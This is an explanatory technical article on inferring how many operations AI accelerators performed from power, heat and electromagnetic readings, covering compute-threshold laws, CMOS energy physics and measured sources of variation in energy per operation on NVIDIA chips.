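# Inferring AI compute use from power, heat and electromagnetic measurements

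## Counting computation from outside the chip

Inferring AI compute use from physical measurements means estimating how many arithmetic operations a set of chips carried out, using the electricity they drew, the heat they gave off or the electromagnetic fields they emitted. An outsider can record all three without access to the software. Interest in the method comes mainly from AI governance. Two laws now in force, in the European Union and California, place duties on developers whose models took more than a certain number of operations to train, and several proposed international agreements would limit or monitor computation in similar terms.

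### What there is to count

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. Examples include NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the A100 (2020) and H100 (2022), and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Accelerators mostly do matrix multiplication. Each layer of a neural network multiplies a grid of input numbers by a grid of learned numbers, its parameters, then applies a simple function to the result and passes it to the next layer. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 99.8% for matrix multiplication's share of the operations in one layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models. Chip designers have built accelerators to suit this work. The H100 has 132 processor blocks, and in one clock cycle each block can do 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers in its matrix circuits, against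 256 operations on 32-bit numbers in its general-purpose circuits.

The operations in a matrix multiplication are easy to count on paper. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix gives a result with m·n entries. Each entry is a sum of k products, which takes k multiplications and, by convention, k additions, so the total is 2·m·k·n operations. For two square matrices with 2,048 rows each, that is about 17 billion.

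An operation here is one addition or multiplication in any number format. The format is the way the chip stores and handles a number. For example, fp32 and fp16 are floating-point formats of 32 and 16 bits, and int8 is an 8-bit integer format. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Policy uses both totals and rates, which are easy to confuse. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an agreement could set its threshold either way. An A100 running at its fp16 peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

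### What the chip executes and what the model requires

The formula 2·m·k·n gives the number of operations the mathematics requires, called model operations. The chip usually executes more than this, and the operations it executes are called hardware operations.

Some of the excess comes from padding. The software splits a large matrix product into fixed-size rectangular tiles. If the matrix does not divide evenly, the software fills the last tiles with zeros, and the chip computes them in full. Pedersen and colleagues measured this on two NVIDIA chips. For matrices of 4,096 rows or more whose sides were multiples of 128, padding added 2–3% on average and about 9% at worst. With awkward sizes, the average rose to about 5%. Below 512 rows, padding could add more than 50%, though large models rarely use matrices that small.

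Recomputation adds much more. Training alternates between a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the network processes data and stores intermediate results. The backward pass uses those results to work out how to adjust each parameter, and takes about twice as many operations. When memory runs short, developers discard the intermediate results and run the forward pass again to recover them, so a training step takes four units of work instead of three. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run on 256 chips in which the training software reported 26% of peak throughput while counters on the chips measured 34%. The software's formula had left out the repeated forward pass, and the reported figure rose to 33% once engineers added it.

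A power meter, a thermometer or an antenna responds to hardware operations. Multiplying zeros costs energy, and so does repeating a calculation.

### Why the peak is a poor guide

A manufacturer's published peak is calculated from the chip's specifications. The H100 has 132 blocks, each performing 4,096 operations per cycle at 1.83 billion cycles a second, which gives 989 trillion fp16 operations a second. The chip would reach this peak only if every matrix circuit were busy on every cycle with the clock at its maximum. Utilization is the chip's actual throughput as a share of its peak in the same number format, and a third is ordinary.

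Chips fall short of their peak partly because they lower their clock speed to stay within power and temperature limits. When Pedersen and colleagues repeatedly ran one large matrix product on an H100, its clock averaged 1.35 GHz, a speed at which the chip can reach at most 74% of its peak, even with no idle time. In real training, chips are often idle until data arrives from memory or other chips finish exchanging results. In one run on 256 H100s, someone had left a debugging option on, which kept the chips idle while ordinary processors exchanged checking messages. Removing the option multiplied utilization by 2.5. Training runs across a group of NVIDIA's own large clusters averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, below the 35–50% that the reviewers considered healthy.

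An inventory of chips and hours therefore leaves the number of operations highly uncertain. In guidelines for model developers, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time, assumes 50% utilization and calculates 6.5×10^23 operations. At 20% utilization, the same hours would give 2.6×10^23.

### Who wants the number

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). About 53,000 A100s could perform that many operations in a week at peak speed, or about 160,000 at a third of peak. Providers of such models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the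 timetable in the Commission's guidelines, the power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026, with a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives it as 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says it is aimed at developers with revenues above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a retreat from direct mandates towards transparency and reporting duties, and says its definitions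 are due for annual updates.

Both laws rely on developers to calculate their own compute. The European Commission lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, and it offers two. One multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak throughput per chip and the utilization. The other approximates training compute as 6·P·D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

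Developers can unintentionally get such calculations badly wrong. On one 288-chip job, NVIDIA's training software calculated utilization as if part of the network handled vectors of 2,048 numbers, when the model had shrunk them to 512. The software reported 54% utilization, but Pedersen and colleagues found that the correct figure was 18%. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's research service, still lists how to verify what providers report among the points that need clarification.

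This may be tolerable for a domestic law, since a regulator can demand documents and fine a company that misreports, but it probably isn't tolerable between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put the state at a strategic disadvantage. An agreement between rival states needs a verifier, an outside party that checks how much the operator of the chips computed and cannot take the operator's figures as given.

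The operations a verifier can measure also differ slightly from those that count under the law. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers need not include recomputation, model evaluations or failed experiments whose results are discarded, and they should count every operation equally, whatever its floating-point precision. A perfect count of hardware operations would therefore normally give an upper limit on the training compute spent on the metered machines. That limit can be well above the compute that providers must count, because full recomputation alone raises the hardware count by a third, slightly more than the 30% error the guidelines allow.

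### Telemetry and analog measurement

A hardware count can come from telemetry or from analog measurements. Telemetry is data that the chip reports about itself, such as its clock frequency or the share of cycles in which its matrix circuits were active. An analog measurement is a reading of a physical quantity by a sensor outside the chip, such as a meter on the power feed, an antenna, a microphone or a thermal camera beside the rack.

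Telemetry has stronger evidence of accuracy. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of active cycles by the ratio of the current clock to the maximum clock, which gives utilization directly, with no knowledge of the model. They tested this on 3,500 matrix products in four number formats. After they corrected for padding, at least 95% of the estimates in every configuration fell within two percentage points of the true utilization. Agreement was weaker on 608 real training jobs, where the counter-based estimates differed from the developers' own figures by 6.2 percentage points on average and mean utilization was 25%. Errors in the developers' formulas caused some of that difference.

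Readings taken on the chip are hard to trust because the operator controls the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a verifier relying on counters, on-chip clocks and memory readings would need tamper-resistant ways to read them and firmware that can prove it is genuine, neither of which exists yet. The same concern applies to any scheme that puts the monitoring inside the accelerator, such as the early proposal in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which firmware on the chip would save occasional snapshots of the network's parameters for inspectors to collect later. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to offer the fullest view of what a chip is doing, but they see severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers, and think that states might have to replace insecure chips.

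Analog sensors avoid this, because their readings reach the verifier without passing through the operator's hardware or software. States could also fit them to existing data centers and guard them physically. But the sensors measure energy, temperature or field strength, and someone has to convert those readings into a number of operations. Baker and colleagues list this conversion as an unsolved technical problem, and give the sensors the modest role of checking that the declared work adds up to the expected total. Where nobody has a motive to cheat, either kind of reading can be used. Kimpson and colleagues, for example, took the energy figures for their own experiments from a counter on the chip.

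### From the signal back to the work

The forward problem is to predict the signal from known work. Given a program, a chip and its settings, an engineer can run the program, record the power and fit a model that predicts the power draw of similar programs. Most research on the power draw of GPUs and data centers takes this approach. Kimpson and colleagues observe that researchers have fitted these models largely in cooperative conditions.

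A verifier faces the inverse problem of inferring a chip's work from the signal it produces. This is harder even with a flawless meter, because different amounts of work can produce the same reading. Suppose a chip draws 200 W more than it does at rest. If each operation adds one picojoule (pJ, a trillionth of a joule), the chip is doing 200 trillion operations a second. If each adds half a picojoule, it is doing 400 trillion. Kimpson and colleagues therefore treat the answer as a range containing every operation count for which some physically possible workload is consistent with the reading. A cooperative operator can help narrow that range by running known programs for calibration, while an operator trying to conceal its compute use can choose workloads that widen it.

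The simplest way to solve the inverse problem is to assume a single value for the energy per operation. The server version of the A100 is rated at 400 W and peaks at 312 trillion fp16 operations a second, which gives about 1.3 pJ per operation. A verifier could then estimate the number of operations by dividing the energy a chip consumed by 1.3 pJ. For a chip that used 67 kWh in a week, the estimate would be 1.9×10^20 operations. This necessarily matches Heim and Koessler's figure, since 67 kWh is 400 W for a week. The EU threshold of 10^25 operations would correspond to 3.6 GWh. The method is appealing because it seems to account for utilization, since a chip that spends half its time waiting should use less energy and so get a lower estimate.

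For the answer to be right, all of the following would have to hold:

- The chip draws exactly 400 W when it runs at its fp16 peak. The rating is a limit for the power supply and cooling, and nothing guarantees that a chip at that limit is also at its peak.
- All the energy goes into operations. The A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew 63 W before any program had started on it, which the formula would turn into nearly 50 trillion operations a second.
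- The verifier knows the number format. With the A100's int8 peak of 624 trillion in place of the fp16 one, the same division gives 0.64 pJ, and with its fp32 peak of 19.5 trillion it gives 20.5 pJ.
- Within one format, every operation costs the same, whatever the operands, wherever they come from and at whatever voltage the chip runs.
- The meter covers the accelerator and nothing else, although in practice it may sit on a feed that also supplies processors, fans and network equipment.
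- The operator has not arranged the work to make operations cheaper than 1.3 pJ.

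## How computation turns into power draw

A chip's power draw rises roughly in a straight line as the chip computes faster, but the line starts well above zero, and its slope depends on the kind of work. Dividing the chip's energy use by 1.3 pJ assumes instead that power draw is proportional to the work done.

### The energy of a switch

Accelerators, like nearly all digital chips, use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits. The basic unit is the logic gate, a few transistors with one or more inputs and an output. Some of the transistors can connect the output to the power supply, and the others can connect it to ground. The output is therefore either at the supply voltage, which represents a 1, or at zero volts, which represents a 0.

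A wire connects a gate's output to the inputs of other gates. The wire and those inputs together act as a small capacitor, which the gate must charge to change its output from 0 to 1. If the capacitance is C and the supply voltage is V, this takes a charge of CV and draws CV² of energy from the supply. Half of this energy is stored in the capacitor, and the transistors turn the other half into heat. When the output returns to 0, the charge drains to ground and the stored half becomes heat as well. A gate whose output stays the same uses very little energy.

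Adding this up over a whole chip gives a standard formula, which Kimpson and colleagues take from a 1992 paper by Chandrakasan, Sheng and Brodersen, *Low-power CMOS digital design*:

P = αCV²f + P_stat

- P is the chip's power draw in watts.
- C is the total capacitance of its logic, including the wires, in farads.
- α is the activity factor, the share of that capacitance that the chip switches in an average clock cycle. It lies between 0 and 1.
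- V is the supply voltage.
- f is the clock frequency, in cycles per second.
- P_stat is static power, which flows whether or not anything switches.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, start from the H100's 80 billion transistors, 1.83 GHz clock and 700 W power rating, and assume that a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle. On those figures the chip uses 0.38 microjoules per cycle, or about 5×10^-17 J per transistor switch. At its peak it completes about 540,000 fp16 operations per cycle, so one operation takes around 15,000 transistor switches and 0.7 pJ. This is a rough guide, since the calculation attributes the whole 700 W to switching.

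Much of the capacitance is in the wires. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 finding that wires accounted for about half of switching power, and they think the share has grown since. Transistors have shrunk, but a centimetre of on-chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, as it did in 2007.

Static power is harder to calculate from first principles. Part of it is leakage, the small current that passes through a transistor even when it is off. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors, each leaking 10 nanoamperes, would draw 520 W while idle. A published leakage figure for FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that came into wide use in the 2010s, gives a total of about 0.01 W. Measurement is a better guide. *Energy Calculus* (2026), which sets out rules for adding up the energy of computations that share a device, gives the idle draw of an A100 as 40–60 W. That includes leakage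 as well as the power drawn by memory, input and output circuits, and anything else that stays on.

### From clock cycles to operations

The formula gives power in terms of the clock frequency, whereas a verifier wants to know the rate of operations. If a chip completes N operations in each cycle, its rate is F = N·f. Replacing f with F/N gives the straight-line model that Kimpson and colleagues use:

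P = rF + P₀, where r = α(C/N)V²

Here r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the overhead power, which is P_stat plus any other draw that does not depend on the computation.

The value of r does not depend on the clock frequency. Suppose a chip's clock speeds up by 10% while everything else stays the same. The chip makes 10% more switches per second, so its power above the overhead rises by 10%, but it also completes 10% more operations per second, so the switching energy per operation stays the same. The same is true of a chip that works in bursts. If it computes for half the time, it does half the switching and half the operations.

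The voltage stays in the formula because it determines how much energy each switch uses. In practice, chips raise their voltage and clock together, since transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster. A faster clock therefore increases the energy per operation, but only because the voltage rises with it. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that an accelerator's voltage moves by about 10% either way, which would change r by a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. They could not test this because they could not set the clock on the cluster they used.

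Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support for the V² rule with *TokenJoule*, a model that predicts the energy use of language models on a given chip. They took the energy use of an A100's components from measurements at 1,410 MHz, scaled it by V², and compared the resulting predictions with the energy use of an A100 locked at 1,065 MHz. Over 127 runs, the average error was 3.4% for running models and 4.4% for training them. A serious mistake in the voltage scaling should have produced larger errors, unless another mistake offset it.

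Leakage belongs in P₀ because it flows at the same rate whether or not the chip is computing. Dividing it among the operations would make the energy per operation fall as the chip ran faster, so the formula would again depend on clock speed. Lowering the chip's voltage reduces P₀ as well as r, because leakage power is the leakage current times the voltage. A small current also runs straight from supply to ground while a gate is changing state, when both groups of transistors briefly conduct. This current belongs in r because it flows only during switching.

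### Marginal and average energy

The slope r is the energy that one more operation adds. Dividing a chip's total energy by its total operations instead gives the average energy per operation, r + P₀/F. The P₀/F term is each operation's share of the overhead, which grows as the chip slows down.

Kimpson and colleagues measured both on an A100. They began each 10-second window with the same burst of fp16 matrix products, which kept the chip busy for 30% of the window. They then ran additional products for between 0% and 48% of the window and let the chip idle for the remainder. The added products multiplied matrices of zeros, which uses the least energy. Since everything else stayed the same, any rise in energy came from the added work. Each added operation used 0.53 pJ in int8 and 0.77 pJ in fp16.

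Dividing total energy by total operations for the same products gives averages of about 0.79 pJ for int8 and 1.16 pJ for fp16, which are 0.26 and 0.39 pJ higher than the previous figures. The extra energy is overhead. It comes to about 80 W for int8 at 308 trillion operations a second and 96 W for fp16 at 247 trillion, the highest rates the chip reached in the tests. Both are close to what the card drew between jobs.

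The table below applies the straight-line model to an A100, with r set to 0.77 pJ and P₀ to a round 80 W. Both values would differ for real workloads, but the pattern would be the same.

| Share of fp16 peak | Operations per second | Power | Average energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 312 trillion | 320 W | 1.03 pJ |
| 50% | 156 trillion | 200 W | 1.28 pJ |
| 20% | 62 trillion | 128 W | 2.05 pJ |
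| 10% | 31 trillion | 104 W | 3.33 pJ |

At a tenth of its peak rate, the chip still draws about a third of its full power. A verifier who calibrated at full load and divided 104 W by 1.03 pJ would estimate 101 trillion operations a second, more than three times the true number. The 1.3 pJ figure is also an average at full load, so using it tends to overstate the work of chips that spend much of their time waiting.

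The average energy per operation is the right figure for working out how much electricity a job uses, or for comparing two jobs that ran at the same rate, since the overhead then cancels. It can also convert energy into operations if the chip ran at the same rate as during calibration. Otherwise the verifier has to subtract the overhead energy for the whole period and divide the remainder by the marginal energy per operation.

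The marginal energy per operation is also the right figure for estimating how much extra work an operator could have fitted into some unexplained energy, because the overhead is present with or without that work. One unexplained kilojoule is enough for 1.9×10^15 int8 operations at the marginal 0.53 pJ each, but only 1.3×10^15 at the average of 0.79 pJ. Using the average would therefore understate how much work the operator could hide.

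A job's average power draw can also depend on what else is running on the device. *Energy Calculus* points out that two computations running at the same time on one device share its static power, whereas two running one after the other each draw it for their own duration.

### How straight the line is

In the fixed-window experiment, a straight line accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in the energy readings in both formats (R² above 0.999). For windows with no added work, the line came within 0.02% of the measured energy. This result is narrow, because each repetition of the same matrix product should add the same energy unless the chip heats up or changes its operating point enough to alter that amount. The median clock rose from 1,275 to 1,410 MHz as the researchers added work, but they found no systematic curve in the results.

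A harder test is whether different computations fall on the same line relating power to operation rate. Kimpson and colleagues ran ten shapes of matrix product whose rates differed by a factor of 60 to 90. For the shapes limited by arithmetic rather than by memory or start-up delays, power followed the operation rate with an R² of 0.99. When they pooled all ten shapes, the points scattered much more widely around the line, although its slope barely changed. A stable slope can therefore be misleading, because it may average over several workloads without describing any of them well.

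This happens because the choices that change a workload's rate usually also change its energy per operation. Each workload has its own line, with roughly the same overhead but a different slope. When the same researchers replaced the int8 products of zeros with blocks from a real language model, they again got R² above 0.999, with slopes about five and six times as steep.

Karfakis and colleagues avoid this problem by counting more than operations. Their model multiplies the amount of each type of activity on the chip by the energy used per unit, sums the results, and adds static power multiplied by time. On an A100, they put one fp16 operation in the matrix circuits at 0.70 pJ and one byte of traffic to main memory at 105 pJ, as much as 150 operations. Two workloads with the same number of operations but different amounts of memory traffic will therefore use different amounts of energy.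 Their running times can still be similar, because a chip can move data while it calculates. Some of the A100 runs they measured had running times within 10% of each other but differed in energy by a factor of up to 6.6.

Adding these separate contributions works well. On groups of two to eight A100s, the average error was 3.0% for training and 6.8% for running models. In *Wattchmen*, Tran, Maiterth and colleagues (2026) ran 90 small test programs containing different mixtures of 90 instructions on the V100, an older NVIDIA chip, and solved for the energy of each individual instruction. They take the exact fit of their equations as support for a linear model, but that is weak evidence, because a system with as many unknowns as equations usually has an exact solution. Their predictions for 16 real programs are a better test, with an average error of 14% on the V100. The average error was 11%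 on the A100 and 12% on the H100.

*FFT, FMM, and Multigrid on the Road to Exascale* (2018) already used a similar model for the GTX 580, an early NVIDIA GPU, with 212 pJ per 64-bit floating-point operation, 513 pJ per byte of memory traffic and a constant 122 W. The energy per operation and per byte has fallen a great deal since then, though the 64-bit figure is not directly comparable with an fp16 one.

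All of these models predict power from known computation. Their accuracy does not carry over to estimating operations from power, because a power meter gives only one total and does not separate arithmetic from memory traffic. To set an upper limit on computation, however, the verifier only needs to know that every added operation uses at least some minimum amount of energy. The relationship between operations and power does not have to be a single straight line.

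### Whether physics sets a useful minimum

Computation uses a minimum amount of energy that no operator could avoid by choosing different software or data. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. Ordinary arithmetic routinely erases information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, and a chip that keeps only the 8 has lost the original numbers. At room temperature, about 300 K, Landauer's limit is 2.9×10^-21 J per bit.

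The fp16 operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured at 0.77 pJ used about 270 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. An operation erases more than one bit, but even if it erased a thousand, the measured energy would still be more than 200,000 times the limit. This makes the limit useless to a verifier. A single A100 running at its rated power uses 67 kWh in a week. At one erased bit per operation, the limit would allow 8×10^28 operations with that energy, which is 8,000 times the EU's threshold for a whole training run.

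A tighter minimum has to come from engineering. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how efficient CMOS chips could ever become, using 4-bit operations because these need the least energy. They considered two costs:

- **Switching transistors.** A switch needs more energy than Landauer's limit to store a bit reliably, and they allow between 3×10^-20 and 10^-18 J. For the number of switches per operation, they start from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at a time. That gives 30, and they allow up to 3,000 to cover control circuits and other extras.
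- **Charging wires.** They assume at least one wire for every switch, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, at a voltage between 0.1 and 0.6 V. They also allow for wires with a tenth of today's capacitance per centimetre, though they think large reductions would be difficult.

Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule. If the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, as Ho and colleagues assume, this is equivalent to 2.9×10^14 fp16 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100 at its peak. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

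I would not treat this as a hard ceiling.

The estimate leaves out reversible or "adiabatic" circuits, which charge and discharge their capacitors slowly and so turn less of the stored energy into heat. Ho and colleagues exclude them because they would require substantially redesigning today's chips. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. The estimate also leaves out analog and optical computing, and designs that compute inside the memory.

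Even if the central estimate were right, it would not help much with the chips now in use. At that efficiency, the A100's 67 kWh would be enough for 7×10^22 fp16 operations, but the chip's peak speed already limits it to 1.9×10^20. A useful minimum energy per operation has to come from measurements of the hardware, and those go out of date. Ho and colleagues cite a trend in which the fp32 efficiency of GPUs doubled about every 2.7 years. A verifier who used the old energy per operation for chips one doubling newer would count only half the operations they ran.

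## Why the energy per operation varies

On a single A100, the average energy per operation can vary by a factor of 25 between matrix multiplications. In the formula r = α(C/N)V², the operand values determine α, the number format and the path of the data determine C/N, and the operating point determines V. The operator controls all of these, and their effects cannot be separated using a power meter.

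### Sixty versions of one multiplication

Kimpson and colleagues measured this range by multiplying two matrices of 2,048 rows on one A100 in 60 different ways, using every combination of:

- **five number formats:** fp32, tf32, fp16, bf16 and int8. The tf32 format is a shortened fp32 that the matrix circuits accept, and bf16 is a 16-bit format with less precision than fp16 but a wider range.
- **two data localities:** the chip either reused one pair of matrices, which in the smaller formats fits in its 40 MB cache, or rotated through eight pairs, so that it had to fetch each pair from main memory.
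- **six sets of operand values:** all zeros, whole numbers from 0 to 3, random numbers with every other column set to zero, two kinds of ordinary random numbers, and a pattern designed to flip every bit of the operand at each step.

They repeated each version for about 1.5 seconds at a time and took the median energy of several runs. They then divided this by the known number of operations to get the average energy per operation, including overhead. The averages ranged from 0.786 pJ for int8 with zeros to 19.5 pJ for fp32 with the bit-flipping pattern.

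To isolate each factor, the researchers held the other two fixed and took the median ratio of the highest to the lowest energy per operation. The median was 13.5 for number format, 1.88 for operand values and 1.04 for locality. The product of the three is 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold range they observed, so the factors act almost independently.

The experiment doesn't capture the effect of voltage, because the clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz. If voltage changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, as assumed, the full range is about 37-fold.

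Knowing the number format removes most of this uncertainty. The fp16 results ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, a factor of two. But all 60 versions were large matrix multiplications that kept the chip busy, and results for other kinds of work can fall far outside the range.

### Number format

Shorter numbers need fewer wires and smaller multipliers, so each operation switches less capacitance. The saving from using int8 instead of fp16 was modest on the A100, where the most efficient fp16 combination used 1.10 pJ per operation, 1.4 times as much as the most efficient int8 combination.

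The 13.5-fold factor reflects a change of circuit as well as a change of format. Most of it comes from fp32, which ran on the A100's general-purpose circuits, while the other four formats ran on its matrix circuits. The general-purpose circuits peak at 19.5 trillion fp32 operations a second, compared with 156 trillion for the matrix circuits in tf32. A general-purpose circuit has to handle an instruction and fetch operands for every few operations. In a matrix circuit, one instruction covers a whole block of multiplications, and each operand is used in several of them.

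Overhead does not explain the gap between fp32 and int8. At no more than 19.5 trillion operations a second, 80 W of overhead adds at least 4 pJ to each fp32 operation, but it also makes up a third of the int8 figure. Subtracting it from both figures slightly increases the ratio between them. Dividing the A100's 400 W rating by its published peak rates gives 2.6 pJ per operation for tf32 and 0.64 pJ for int8, so a rough guess is that format alone accounts for a factor of four.

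Native fp32 operations also used much more energy than bf16 ones on newer hardware. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compared two ways of multiplying fp32 matrices on a GB200, which belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. One used the fp32 circuits. The other split each number into bf16 pieces and replaced every fp32 multiplication with nine bf16 ones in the matrix circuits. The fp32 circuits drew less power but took more than twice as long, and for matrices of 2,048 rows or more the bf16 version did about 40% more useful work per joule. One bf16 operation therefore used at most a thirteenth of the energy of a native fp32 operation. On the A100, the highest energy per operation measured for fp32 was only nine times the highest for fp16. A wider gap on newer chips would fit Pedersen and colleagues' observation that NVIDIA has put most of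 its additional transistors into the matrix circuits.

The same test shows that a verifier who does not know the number format can badly misjudge the number of operations from energy use. A user can switch on the bf16 version with one software setting, and the chip then carries out about nine times as many hardware operations while using nearly 30% less energy.

The five formats also do not cover all the arithmetic the A100 can do. Kimpson and colleagues describe int8 as the arithmetic that uses the least energy on the device, but *The Tensor-Core Beamformer* (2025) ran matrix multiplications on an A100 with 1-bit numbers. Few neural networks use 1-bit numbers, but a minimum energy measured in int8 is still not a minimum for the chip.

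### Operand values

A wire uses energy when its voltage changes, so the energy of a multiplication depends on how many bits have changed since the previous one. If every operand is zero, the input wires never change. The most demanding pattern in the A100 experiment alternated between 0101... and 1010..., which flips every input bit at every step.

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found a similar effect in fp64, the 64-bit format common in scientific computing. They multiplied matrices of 16,384 rows on the A100s of the Perlmutter supercomputer. When all the elements of each matrix had the same value, the chip drew 239 W and did 19.4 trillion operations a second. With random elements, it drew 398 W and did 18.6 trillion. Random elements therefore raised the energy per operation from 12.3 pJ to 21.4 pJ, a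 factor of 1.74.

They also found that the arrangement of the values matters as much as the values. The chip drew less power when processing a matrix that was half zeros than a fully random one if the zeros lay together in large blocks. When the zeros and random numbers alternated finely, it drew as much power as it did with no zeros.

In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) tested more input patterns in fp32, fp16 and int8 on an A100 with a 300 W limit. Changing the input data altered the power draw by up to 38%. Spreading the values more widely made little difference, but the chip drew less power when the matrices contained few distinct values, when their bits were similar, or when their elements were sorted. The same trends appeared on a V100 and an H100. Gregersen and colleagues think bit flips are the cause. Across their experiments, power tended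 to fall as the bits of paired operands became more alike, though not consistently.

These figures all include overhead, so they understate the effect. In the fp16 results of Kimpson and colleagues, overhead was about 0.39 pJ per operation. Subtracting it from both ends of the range, 1.10 and 2.19 pJ, raises the ratio from 2.0 to about 2.5. The true ratio may be higher, because the patterns that used the most energy per operation pushed the card to its power limit.

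Running time does not reliably indicate which operands take less energy to process. Random values slowed the multiplication by 4% in the Perlmutter experiment, where the chip was close to its power limit. Gregersen and colleagues chose a matrix size that avoided the limit, and their running times agreed to within microseconds whatever the data. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews both results and warns against assuming that a change in power will be accompanied by a change in speed on every chip.

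For ordinary work, the uncertainty is smaller than the full range suggests. In a separate fp16 test by Kimpson and colleagues, both kinds of random numbers used nearly as much energy as the bit-flipping pattern. Real neural network data probably falls near the top of the range too. The lowest energies come from matrices of zeros, which produce no useful result.

An operator might still be able to make useful work use less energy. The order of the neurons in a network layer is arbitrary, so a developer can rearrange the parameters without changing the network's output. Gregersen and colleagues propose sorting the parameters to save power. They had not yet tested this on a real model, so it is unclear how much of the range in energy use between zeros and random numbers useful work can cover.

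### Distance the data travels

Moving an operand requires charging the wires along its route, and longer wires take more energy to charge because they have more capacitance. Main memory is on separate chips, so data stored there has farther to travel. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis by Mark Horowitz in which reading from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading from on-chip memory.

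Locality changed the energy per operation by only 4% because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times. Multiplying two fp16 matrices of 2,048 rows takes 17 billion operations on 17 MB of input, or about 1,000 operations per byte. At the 105 pJ per byte that Karfakis and colleagues used for the A100's main memory, fetching the input adds only 0.1 pJ to each operation. This roughly agrees with the 4% difference, which is 0.04–0.09 pJ on the measured fp16 energies.

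The 4% probably understates the total effect of distance, because the experiment changed only whether data came from the cache or from main memory. Data also has to travel from the cache to the circuits that use it. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, measured these stages separately on a B200, another Blackwell chip, while it multiplied fp8 matrices of 8,192 rows. Moving data used 17.9% of the energy. Reads from main memory accounted for 3.8 percentage points of this, and reads from the cache for 8.0. The rest of the 17.9% was used to deliver data to the processor blocks and pass it between the two pieces of silicon that make up the chip.

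Better software can reduce this traffic. Liu and colleagues rewrote the kernel, the program that carries out the multiplication on the chip, to work on larger tiles and reuse each number more after loading it. Data movement fell to 12.6% of the energy, and total energy fell by 5.5%, with the same chip, format and number of required multiplications.

### Clock and voltage

The factor of 1.5 assumes that the whole chip follows the V² rule, but real chips are less uniform. On the B200, Liu and colleagues found that voltage hardly changes at low clock speeds and rises steeply near the maximum. Slowing the chip slightly from its top speed therefore saves energy on each operation, but slowing it further saves almost no switching energy and increases each operation's share of the overhead. The processor blocks and the cache also have separate voltages, and the main memory runs at a fixed speed,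 so a lower clock reduces the energy of some parts of an operation but not others.

The effect of slowing the clock also depends on the program. NVIDIA's *Energy Efficiency GTC* (2024) presents measurements of seven applications on an H100, including a language model with 13 billion parameters. As the clock slowed, power fell in all of them and running times lengthened, both by amounts that varied between applications.

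Large matrix multiplications often push a chip to its power limit, which is about 1,000 W for the B200. The chip then lowers its clock and voltage until its average draw matches the limit. At that point the power reading doesn't show how fast the chip is computing, because the chip draws the same power however efficient the work is. The rate of computation equals the power limit divided by the average energy per operation. Liu and colleagues wrote a kernel that used 5.6% less energy than the best version in NVIDIA's library and finished 5.2% faster, with the chip at the 1,000 W limit in both cases.

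### Arithmetic-heavy and memory-heavy work

When a language model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so each parameter the chip loads is used in many operations. Training also processes tokens in bulk. Both are compute-bound, meaning that the speed of the arithmetic limits how fast they run. When the model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time and has to load all its parameters again for each one. This work is memory-bound, because the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time while data loads.

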